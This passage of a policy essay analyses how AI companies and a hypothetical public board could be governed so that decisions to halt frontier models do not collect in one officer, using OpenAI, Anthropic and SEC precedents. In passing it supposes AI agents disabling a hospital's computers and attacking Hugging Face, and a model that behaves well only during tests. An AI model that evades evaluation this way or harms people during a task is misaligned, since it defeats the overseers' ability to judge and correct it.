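The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no examples. A day later, news outlets reported that they were asking him to return, under pressure from investors and staff. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, according to Fan and Nguyen, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned, and Sutskever signed it too.

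Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor as chair, the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three of the four remaining directors still had a majority. They gave way because most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its job offers to those employees made their threat to leave credible.

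This outcome is discouraging for anyone who relies on a board's formal powers. But dismissing a popular chief executive is harder than delaying a model. Shear said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees who would resign to defend their boss might accept three more months of testing, particularly if the directors explained what the tests had found.

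The directors also made the decision harder to defend. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that they had acted within their discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the exact causes are still in dispute three years later. Toner has since said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, they lacked the information they needed to use their majority well.

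### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of the first members, so he was helping to review his own decisions. By September he and Taylor had left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

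OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions before allowing the change.

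Under Delaware's conditions, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require the company to take safety measures. It can halt a release even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although Kolter may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits.

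These terms avoid the usual problem of a strong chair, because Kolter can lead a decision to stop a release but doesn't run OpenAI's staff or answer for its revenue. His committee's weakness is that it depends on evidence from people who work for Altman. The Foundation's board also chooses the committee's members, and in 2025 most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who didn't sit on the company's board, including Kolter.

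Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, which may have helped OpenAI meet that deadline. He once led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he was encouraged that the committee's other members took it seriously.

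Christiano's views and training make the committee less likely to overlook a subtle warning in a test report. He can't stop a model alone. If the four members from 2024 are all still serving, he is the fifth, and he would need two of them to agree with him when everyone attends. His colleagues might defer to him too readily, as boards tend to do with their obvious expert, but Kolter's knowledge of machine learning makes this less likely.

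OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models in August 2026 and more of it in September. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It isn't clear whether the committee, the full board or Altman's executives made these decisions. Christiano's statement, which appeared between the two pauses, doesn't discuss them. The committee clearly has the power to shelve a release, but Delaware's conditions do not mention a power to stop training. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever overruled the company or has only agreed with executives who had already decided to stop.

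### How Anthropic's trust fills seats on the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, under arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November stock-market listing, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but gives it no vote on other stockholder matters and no claim on profits.

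The trust's majority on the seven-seat board is less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how each seat is filled.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Other stockholders, among whom the founders cast just over half of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal |

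HeadTopics reports that Anthropic's founders are likely to control the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, will sit on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over its board, and is therefore exempt. The exemption lets Amodei help choose directors, even though it results from a trust meant to restrain the executives.

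If the trust's three directors always voted together, and so did the three elected by other stockholders, either group could win with the seventh director's support, or the two groups could win together. The seventh director would then have a third of the voting power by the Banzhaf index, as much as each group of three. Directors are free to vote as they judge best, and blocs this rigid are unlikely. But the founders have a say in choosing the seventh director, who would cast the deciding vote if the two groups disagreed.

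A vacancy strengthened the founders' position further before the listing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted in a forum comment. By early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left six directors, three of them appointed by the trust, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. If the trust's appointees had wanted to stop a model and the other three directors had disagreed, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided the outcome.

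### Who the trustees are and what can override them

Four trustees now serve and the fifth seat is empty, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October.

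All four have impressive careers, but none is known for AI safety research. Christiano, a specialist in the field, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024 and now helps to oversee Anthropic's main rival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The lack of safety expertise matters less than it would on a board that approved models, because trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They need to judge whether directors are doing their job, and Bernanke's experience of running a powerful committee may be more useful for that than a background in computer science.

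The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA. If they reject its advice, the trust has to work through the board. The trustees would need to learn of the problem, agree on a response, replace one or more directors and wait for the new board to vote. This could change the company's direction over months, but it would be far too slow for an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face.

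Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, loops reports, so no President or investor can pick them. But a trustee who loses colleagues' support may lose the seat within a year. If the trustees decide by majority, three of the five could over time replace the other two with people who agree with them. While only four serve, they may split evenly over whether to remove a director, who would then presumably stay.

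Stockholders can also overrule the trustees. Lawyers who helped to design the trust give one of the few accounts of how this works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They write that it takes a supermajority of stockholders, that the size of this supermajority increases over time as the technology becomes more powerful, and that Anthropic regards the trust as a modest experiment.

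Critics have long complained that the power to override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might make it useless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops examined the company's charter and found no provision for overriding the trust, so the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The prospectus made the position clearer later that month. In thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

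Anthropic's employees vote on whether to overrule the trustees through special shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These voters include the executives whom the trustees are supposed to check. The executives can't overrule the trustees alone, but OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

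### Seven founders and one share

The founders' power comes from another single share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary stockholder matters. The seven founders hold it through a company they own. By Lichtenberg's figures, their own stock is only about a tenth of Anthropic, but selling more shares to the public can't dilute their majority.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control the outcome. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could direct most of the stockholder vote.

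This small board pools the judgments of seven people, but those judgments may be much alike. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since. Two of the seven are siblings, and six work at a company that the seventh, Dario Amodei, runs. Someone who must persuade three close colleagues still has to give reasons, unlike a founder with sole control. But if Amodei is wrong about a model, the others may well be wrong for the same reasons.

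When the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. A new owner would then need more than one annual election to replace the board. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust should gain influence as the founders leave. But if AI becomes dangerous in the next few years, that influence will come too late to be much use.

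### Companies where one person has the votes

Mark Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive of Meta, and held about 61% of its stockholder votes in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each. By the Banzhaf index, someone with more than half of the votes has all of the power. Meta's directors could vote to stop a model, but Zuckerberg could replace them. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts but not on the release of an AI model.

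The Straits Times cites Meta as an example of what such control can cost. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholder activists who had raised them at annual meetings. A more independent board might have made the same mistakes, but it would have had to take the warnings more seriously because the activists could have won a vote.

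Elon Musk has similar power over xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. SpaceX's stock-market listing concentrated power in Musk, which The Straits Times contrasts with Anthropic's decision to spread control among seven people. xAI was once a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 2024, which shows that such a commitment does little to restrain a person who can cancel it.

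G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a safety board made up entirely of insiders. Under the framework it published in February 2025, its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Four executives can meet within the hour and already know the models. A lawyer and a risk specialist may also notice things the two responsible-AI executives miss.

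All four, however, depend on G42 for their salaries and promotions. The head of responsible AI presumably reports to the chief responsible AI officer, so two of the four votes may not be independent. The board is useful for catching honest mistakes before a release, but it is unlikely to stop a model that the company's leaders are determined to sell. OpenAI's committee is freer to refuse a release but has less direct knowledge, so a company could sensibly have both kinds of body.

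### The White House Accord's independent committee

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to have controls on its models, with an internal team and then an outside auditor to check them. The last check is an independent board committee, which would receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

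An important weakness of company boards is that the chief executive's staff control everything the directors read. The outside auditor could correct this if its report reaches the directors directly. But the National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't define an independent auditor or require companies to publish the reports. A company may hire and pay its own auditor, and if the chief executive chooses the firm, the committee could receive an honest report from the least demanding one available.

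The accord also does not specify how the committee should operate or what it must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could comply with a committee of two that meets twice a year and can only make recommendations, or with one like OpenAI's, which can halt a release. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, so nobody can force a company to choose the stronger committee.

Anthropic has a safety and risk committee whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both owe their seats to the trust. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree. Either member could therefore block a release that needs the committee's approval, which is a strong safeguard, but could also prevent the committee from voting to stop a release by staying away.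 Neither man is an AI researcher, so they would probably rely heavily on Anthropic's staff or the outside auditor to explain a test result.

The meaning of "independent" is a bigger problem at Meta and xAI, where a director can meet the stock exchange definition and still owe the seat to Zuckerberg or Musk. Exchange rules generally treat directors as independent if they have no job or significant business relationship with the company.

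### Requiring a safety committee by law

Before the accord, law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen had similarly proposed amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. Companies could then no longer decide whether to have one, or abolish it when it became inconvenient.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is a good model for safety committees. It requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. The committee hires, pays and supervises the outside auditor, and it can spend the company's money on its own advisers. Companies with a controlling stockholder must comply too. Anthropic uses its "controlled company" exemption for the nominating committee, but its audit committee is entirely independent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A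 law that applied the same rules to safety committees would fill the accord's most important omission by taking the choice of evaluator away from management.

If Delaware alone changed its law, companies could incorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did when it moved to Texas in 2024. Federal rules for listed companies would not cover private ones. A federal requirement for every developer above a certain size would avoid both problems, although Congress has usually left the internal affairs of private companies to the states.

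A legal requirement to have a safety committee would not have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023, because no law can make employees stay. It would help more in an ordinary dispute about one model. A committee with its own evaluator could show staff why it had refused to approve the model, and any rival that hired the dissatisfied engineers would have to have a safety committee too.

### The companies' case for executive control

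The companies' best argument is that executives need protection from investors. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warns that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the need for protection with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to stockholders would have obliged them to accept it even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have room to refuse such an offer, and at Anthropic the founders' votes make it hard for investors to punish directors who do.

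Founder control isn't necessarily bad for investors either. According to Lichtenberg, the finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with several classes of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control. The figures also measure investors' returns, not safety.

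Executives can also argue that they understand their models better than directors who meet a few times a year. Some executives have slowed down voluntarily, as Amodei did with the training of Anthropic's next model, but investors welcomed that delay, so it doesn't show what he would do if they objected. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow its overall pace unless the rest of the industry does too.

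The public has little legal recourse if executives put profit ahead of the company's mission. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but only stockholders can sue them if they don't. A town whose hospital lost power because of a rogue AI agent could seek damages on other grounds, but it could not ask a court to enforce the company's mission.

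The companies' argument also doesn't justify all the powers they use it to defend. Founders who fear a takeover or an impatient investor need enough votes to defeat them, but they don't need to influence the choice of the seventh director, hire the safety evaluator or make the final decision on a release. OpenAI has accepted a committee that can halt its models, and this hasn't given outside investors control of the company. Anthropic could give its own committee the same power without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

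## Safeguards against decisions collecting in one officer

A company or legislature can give a committee the power to halt a model, but the members may stop using it. They may delegate it to the chair for convenience, or never hear about the cases in which they would have used it. Older boards have adopted various rules to prevent this. All of them take time or money, and a determined chair can get around any one of them.

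### Decisions the board may not delegate

The simplest safeguard is a list of decisions that members must make themselves, so that the chair doesn't end up deciding large matters along with small ones. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed letting the SEC delegate more of its work, and the agency's chair, William Cary, had to tell a Senate subcommittee where delegation would stop. In *Statement of William L. Cary* (1961), he said that the commissioners should keep at least general rules, proposals for new laws and referrals for criminal prosecution. They could delegate details such as how many copies of a document a company must file.

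Cary thought the commissioners should decide what to delegate, and expected some trial and error. That approach is reasonable for AI, since nobody yet knows which decisions about models will become routine. However, if three members can adopt a list of decisions reserved for the full board, the same number can later shorten it. Congress later put the ban on delegating the power to make general rules into the SEC's statute. An AI law could likewise reserve the first approval of a new model for the full board, and let the board add other decisions to the list.

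The main drawback of listing decisions reserved for the board is that those decisions must wait for a quorum. A chair can also avoid the list by describing a new model as an update, or by splitting one large change into several small ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a useful rule that lets a majority of the commissioners decide, in doubtful cases, whether a matter belongs to them. An AI board could also add up the changes to a model since the board's last vote and treat the model as new once its abilities had grown by a set amount.

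### Call-up rights at the SEC and the FTC

At the SEC, one member's vote is enough to bring a delegated decision before the commission for review. The FTC's rule, which comes from another of Kennedy's 1961 plans, reprinted in the U.S. Code, requires "a majority of the Commission less one member", or two votes out of five. Kennedy wanted to preserve the commission's bipartisan character. The cap on party membership means that a full commission has at least two members from outside the majority party, who can together demand a review. The US Supreme Court also sets its threshold at one vote less than a majority, agreeing to hear a case if four of its nine justices want to.

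Kennedy's plan for the SEC would also have required two votes for a review. Cary told the senators that any important matter would almost certainly get them. That is less likely when only one member has the expertise to recognise a problem. Suppose each of the chair's four colleagues would independently ask for a review of 30% of the chair's unsound decisions and 5% of the sound ones.

| Votes needed to call up a decision | Unsound decisions reviewed | Sound decisions reviewed |
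|---|---|---|
| One, as at the SEC | 76% | 19% |
| Two, as at the FTC | 35% | 1% |

The FTC's rule wastes much less of the board's time but misses most of the bad decisions. In practice it would catch somewhat more of them, because a worried member can try to persuade a colleague. One vote is the better threshold for an AI board whose chair's mistakes could be dangerous.

A call-up right also needs to take effect in time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commission consideration of actions made pursuant to delegated authority*, SEC staff actions take effect immediately, but a call-up normally suspends them until the commission orders otherwise. If the matter has parties, such as a company in a dispute, the commission has only ten days to order a review on its own initiative.

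Suspending a staff decision for review can cause a long delay. On 1 July 2025 SEC staff approved the conversion of a Grayscale cryptocurrency fund into one that trades on an exchange. The next day the agency suspended the approval so that the commissioners could review it, according to The Block's *US SEC hits pause on Grayscale crypto ETF conversion* (2025). The suspension had no end date. Eleven weeks later, on 17 September, the commissioners set aside the staff's decision and approved the listing themselves, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Order Setting Aside Action by Delegated Authority* (2025).

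On the same day, the SEC narrowed the call-up right for another kind of decision. When staff declare a company's registration statement effective, the company can start selling its shares at once. The SEC argued in the Federal Register (2025) that an automatic suspension during a review could interrupt sales, worsen the company's financing or make the offering fail. A single commissioner can still demand a review, but sales now continue unless the full commission decides to suspend them. The commission must weigh the likelihood of inadequate disclosure against the harm from stopping sales.

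The SEC's reasoning is sensible for share sales, where it can still issue a stop order later. But the change shows how a chair with a majority could weaken a call-up right without abolishing it, because the statute guarantees the review but not the suspension. The SEC classed the change as procedural, took no public comments and put it into force two days after adopting it.

If a chair approved an AI model and the developer published its weights the same afternoon, a review the next morning would be too late to stop the release. The law should therefore make delegated approvals take effect only after a delay, perhaps ten days, so that members can object first. This would slow every routine update slightly, but it would avoid interrupting a product that customers had already begun to use.

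### Random review and targeted call-up

Take again the chair and four colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, and whose majority is right 83.7% of the time. If the board reviews a random quarter of the chair's decisions, overall accuracy is

$$0.75\times 70\% + 0.25\times 83.7\% = 73.4\%$$

The board gains a quarter of the possible improvement by doing a quarter of the work.

Members can do better by choosing to review the decisions most likely to be mistaken. Reversing the chair takes at least three of the four other members. When they review a decision, they reverse it 65% of the time if the chair was wrong and 8% of the time if the chair was right.

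| Which 25 of the chair's 100 decisions the board reviews | Mistakes among them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 7.5 on average | 73.4% |
| A selection that includes half of the chair's 30 mistakes | 15 | 78.9% |
| Only decisions that the chair got right | 0 | 67.9% |

A well-informed selection gains more than twice as much as a random one. If all four colleagues studied every case and called up only those in which at least three of them disagreed with the chair, they would call up about a quarter of the cases and reach the full 83.7%, but delegation would save them no reading time.

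As the last row of the table shows, a chair who controls what members hear can make the call-up right worse than useless by drawing attention to harmless decisions and away from doubtful ones. For targeting to work, members need to know that a decision exists, what has changed in the model, what the evaluators found and how long they have to object. A two-page notice can give them most of this if the evaluators write it and the chair can't edit it.

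A board should still review some decisions at random, because the chair can't predict which ones will be chosen. If the board reverses many of these decisions, members will know that the notices they receive have been leaving out something important.

### Expiry dates and ratification deadlines

A delegation without an end date can outlast the reason for it. When the National Labor Relations Board delegated its powers at the end of 2007, shortly before losing its quorum, it set the delegation to end when the board had three members again, which took 27 months. A calendar date would have been a firmer limit, but it would also have stopped the board's work if the board lacked the votes to renew the delegation. An AI board could let only routine updates continue if a delegation expired this way.

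A chair can make the renewal of delegations meaningless by putting twenty of them into one motion at the end of a long meeting. The board should renew each delegation separately, with a list of every decision the chair made under it. A member who saw that "minor updates" had included three new abilities might then vote to define the term more narrowly.

Ratification deadlines are meant to stop an officer's emergency order from becoming permanent because nobody votes on it. The SEC's duty officer must submit each urgent action to the other commissioners for affirmation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disposition of Commission Business* (1977) requires this at the "earliest practicable date" but sets no deadline. If the commissioners never vote, the action stands, although any one of them can demand a review.

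California has a stricter rule for cities and counties. A local official's emergency proclamation lapses after seven days unless the city council or county board ratifies it, so an official who wants it to last has a reason to call a meeting. The SEC's rule gives an officer no such reason.

If an AI board with such a deadline failed to assemble, someone else, such as a judge, would still need to decide in its place. A chair could get around the deadline by letting an order expire and issuing the same one the next day. The FRONTIER Act's ban on a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different would prevent this.

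### The right to raise a subject and the staff to pursue it

Call-up rights don't help when the chair has made no decision. If a chair never schedules a discussion of a worrying model, members need the right to put it on the agenda. A single member of the Federal Election Commission can do this. At the SEC, any member can withdraw a matter from written voting and force a joint discussion, but only the chair or duty officer can submit a matter for written voting.

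Minority agenda rights take up meeting time, and a member could use them to attract publicity or embarrass colleagues. Limiting each member to one item per meeting would limit these problems. The chair could most easily undermine these rights by scheduling the item last, with no staff paper. A right to raise a subject should therefore include a right to a vote by a fixed date and some staff time to prepare a proposal. Even a majority can struggle without staff, as the FDIC's directors found in 2021.

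Members also need their own staff, because the agency's main staff depend on the chair for assignments and promotions. Each member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints the staff of their own office and has a legal right to all information relevant to their duties. When they think it necessary, the directors of the commission's main safety offices may also report directly to the commissioners. A five-member AI board would need ten engineers to give each member two, and skilled engineers are expensive and scarce. It would be cheaper to give each member one engineer and the right to question any evaluator privately.

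A legal right to information can still fail if the chair's staff answer slowly or members don't know what to ask for. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's ethics board could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose manager wants to release a model despite a serious flaw. They also warn that handling such reports badly could make matters worse. An AI board could let evaluators and staff write to all the members at once, so the chair couldn't intercept the report and the writer wouldn't have to guess which member to trust.

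Companies can also bypass a board by announcing a decision before telling its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board of eleven. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues. The resignations embarrassed Axon but left it with almost no board. A right to advance notice, with a ban on announcements until the board had met, would have given the members a better option.

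### Published votes and dissents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes each commissioner's vote and written comments on many matters. This makes it harder for a chair to present a contested decision as unanimous. Published dissents also let a later board, a court or a journalist read the argument that the majority rejected.

Publication can make members more cautious, however. In 1993 members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee learned that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage later found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. An AI board could publish votes and reasons but keep the discussion itself confidential for several years. It would also have to remove details that could help someone misuse a model, and a chair could use this as an excuse to cut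 the strongest part of a dissent. The dissenting member should therefore be able to appeal to someone other than the chair.

A record with no dissents can be a warning sign. Five members who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time would all agree in only 17% of cases. If a board is unanimous in nearly all of its difficult cases, its members may be exceptionally able or share the same evidence, but they may also be following the chair. In an extreme version of this idea in the Babylonian Talmud, a unanimous vote to convict set the accused free.

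### Rotating and plural chairs

Boards can also limit how long one person holds the chair's powers. The SEC does this for urgent decisions by rotating its duty officer weekly, but its rules let the chair, or someone the chair names, choose the officer. A chair could therefore put a compliant colleague on duty during an important week. Publishing the rota a year ahead would make this harder.

Rotating the chair, as the Federal Election Commission does every year, can move power to a permanent staff director who knows the agency better than any temporary chair. A board that rotates its chair should therefore let a majority appoint and dismiss the staff director.

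Meta's Oversight Board spreads these powers more widely. It began in 2020 with four co-chairs. Panels of five members decide its cases, and a majority of the full board must approve a panel's decision before it becomes final, so members who weren't on the panel can stop a decision they think is wrong. No co-chair needs to read every file. The board doesn't publish which members sat on a panel. This protects them from pressure, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether some members decide more cases than others.

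Co-chairs don't guarantee independence, since the person who appoints them can choose people who agree. Facebook (now Meta) picked the four original co-chairs of its Oversight Board, who then helped choose the other members. A full board may also approve its panels' decisions without reading much. Small panels would suit the EU's 60-member scientific panel better than a five-member board, where three members are a majority. A small board could instead split the chair's job, with one member setting the agenda and another supervising the staff. They might disagree about priorities, but neither could both delay a test and keep the delay off the agenda.

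### Whether a public register would reveal concentration

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a board or its chair made a decision. In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two documents that might help. A decision register would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and what happened afterwards. A governance map would list who holds each important power, who can override them and which body must be told of an override. They ask AI companies to publish both voluntarily, but a public board could also publish them.

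The register would cover final releases and earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A chair can have the most influence over these earlier choices while attracting the least attention. The public would see only a summary, while an independent supervisor would read the full record and know the names of those who objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number would be how many decisions changed after a challenge.

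The register might still mislead readers about boards, because it requires a named person, not a committee, as the owner of each decision. If a board listed its chair as the owner of everything, a decision that five people had argued over for a month would look the same as one the chair had made alone. Recording all the votes would solve this. A simple count of decisions could also mislead, because a chair who approved forty trivial updates while the board decided ten major releases would have made 80% of the decisions but few of the important ones.

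The governance map has the opposite weakness, since it shows formal powers but not who uses them. In November 2023 a map of OpenAI would have shown a nonprofit board with complete control, but not the employees who forced it to reverse its decision. The two documents would be most useful together. If the map showed that the board had power over evaluations, but the register showed the chair choosing every evaluator, readers would know that the power had moved to the chair. Neither document would reveal a subject the chair had kept off the agenda unless members could record their rejected requests in the register.

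Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, and they describe their fifty historical examples as illustrations, not evidence. But the proposal is easy to try, and a company's refusal to publish even the map would suggest that it lacks confidence in its own arrangements.

### An illustration: rules for a five-member AI board

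The following rules are an illustration, not a proposal from any of the sources. They assume a law that forbids releasing a new frontier model without the board's approval. Congress would need to put the rules in the statute, because three board members could otherwise repeal them.

1. **Votes.** Three members make a quorum, and every approval needs three votes regardless of attendance. The chair has no casting vote.
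2. **Reserved decisions.** Only the board may approve a new model, make general rules, choose evaluators, define a minor update or lift a halt. If it is unclear whether a decision is reserved, a majority decides.
3. **Delegation.** The chair may approve minor updates. This power ends after twelve months unless the board renews it.
4. **Call-up.** An approved update takes effect after ten days. During that time any member can suspend it for up to 21 days, and the board must vote before the suspension ends. The board also reviews one update in ten at random.
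5. **Agenda.** Each member may add one item to any meeting. Two members can call a meeting.
6. **Evidence.** Developers' filings and evaluators' reports go to all five members at the same time. Each member hires one engineer.
7. **Emergencies.** A duty officer can halt a model. The post rotates weekly among the four members other than the chair, on a rota fixed a year ahead. The board meets within two days, and three votes lift the halt. If there are not three votes to keep or lift it by day 14, a federal judge decides.
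8. **Publication.** The board publishes every vote, dissent and delegated decision within 30 days, including decisions not to order a halt.
9. **The chair.** Members elect the chair for two years. A majority appoints the staff director.

Suppose a developer files a model that it describes as a minor update.

| Day | What happens | Who decides | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chair accepts the developer's description, but the board's biologist notices a new laboratory skill. The board votes to treat the model as new. | Three members | No member reads the filing closely |
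| 8 | The board chooses two evaluators and sets the standard the model must meet. | Three members | The developer limits the evaluators' access |
| 78 | The evaluators report to all five members. | The evaluators | The model behaves well only during tests |
| 85 | Each member writes down a judgment before the chair speaks. | Each member alone | The others copy the biologist |
| 92 | The board approves the model by three votes to two, with the laboratory skill switched off. | Three members | The majority is wrong |
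| 120 | The chair approves an update, and members have ten days to object. | The chair, subject to call-up | The update restores the skill, and nobody notices |

The failure on day 78 is the most serious because no voting rule can correct a misleading test. The failure on day 120 is easier to prevent. The evaluators could, for instance, rerun the test that led to the original condition.

Suppose a hospital network reports late on a Saturday that an AI agent is disabling its computers. The duty officer that week is the board's lawyer. She calls an evaluator, who traces the agent to an approved model, and at one in the morning she orders the developer to suspend it. If the evaluator couldn't identify the model, she would have nobody to send the order to, which was the problem during the July attack on Hugging Face. If she wrongly decided not to act, the decision would go to the other members,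 and any two of them could call a meeting, but hours might pass before they did.

On Monday four members meet by telephone while the fifth is travelling. They split two to two on whether to lift the halt. It continues because lifting it takes three votes, and the chair, who wants to lift it, can't break the tie. On Thursday the fifth member returns, reads the evaluator's report and votes to let the model resume with its agent functions switched off. The two members who had wanted to lift the halt accept the condition, and the board adopts it by three votes to two. If the fifth seat had been vacant and the other four had remained divided, a judge would have decided on day 14.

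The rules would not protect the board from a President who wanted the model back in use and could dismiss members at will. The President could dismiss the two members who had voted to keep the halt. The remaining three would still make a quorum and could lift the halt two days later without any conditions.
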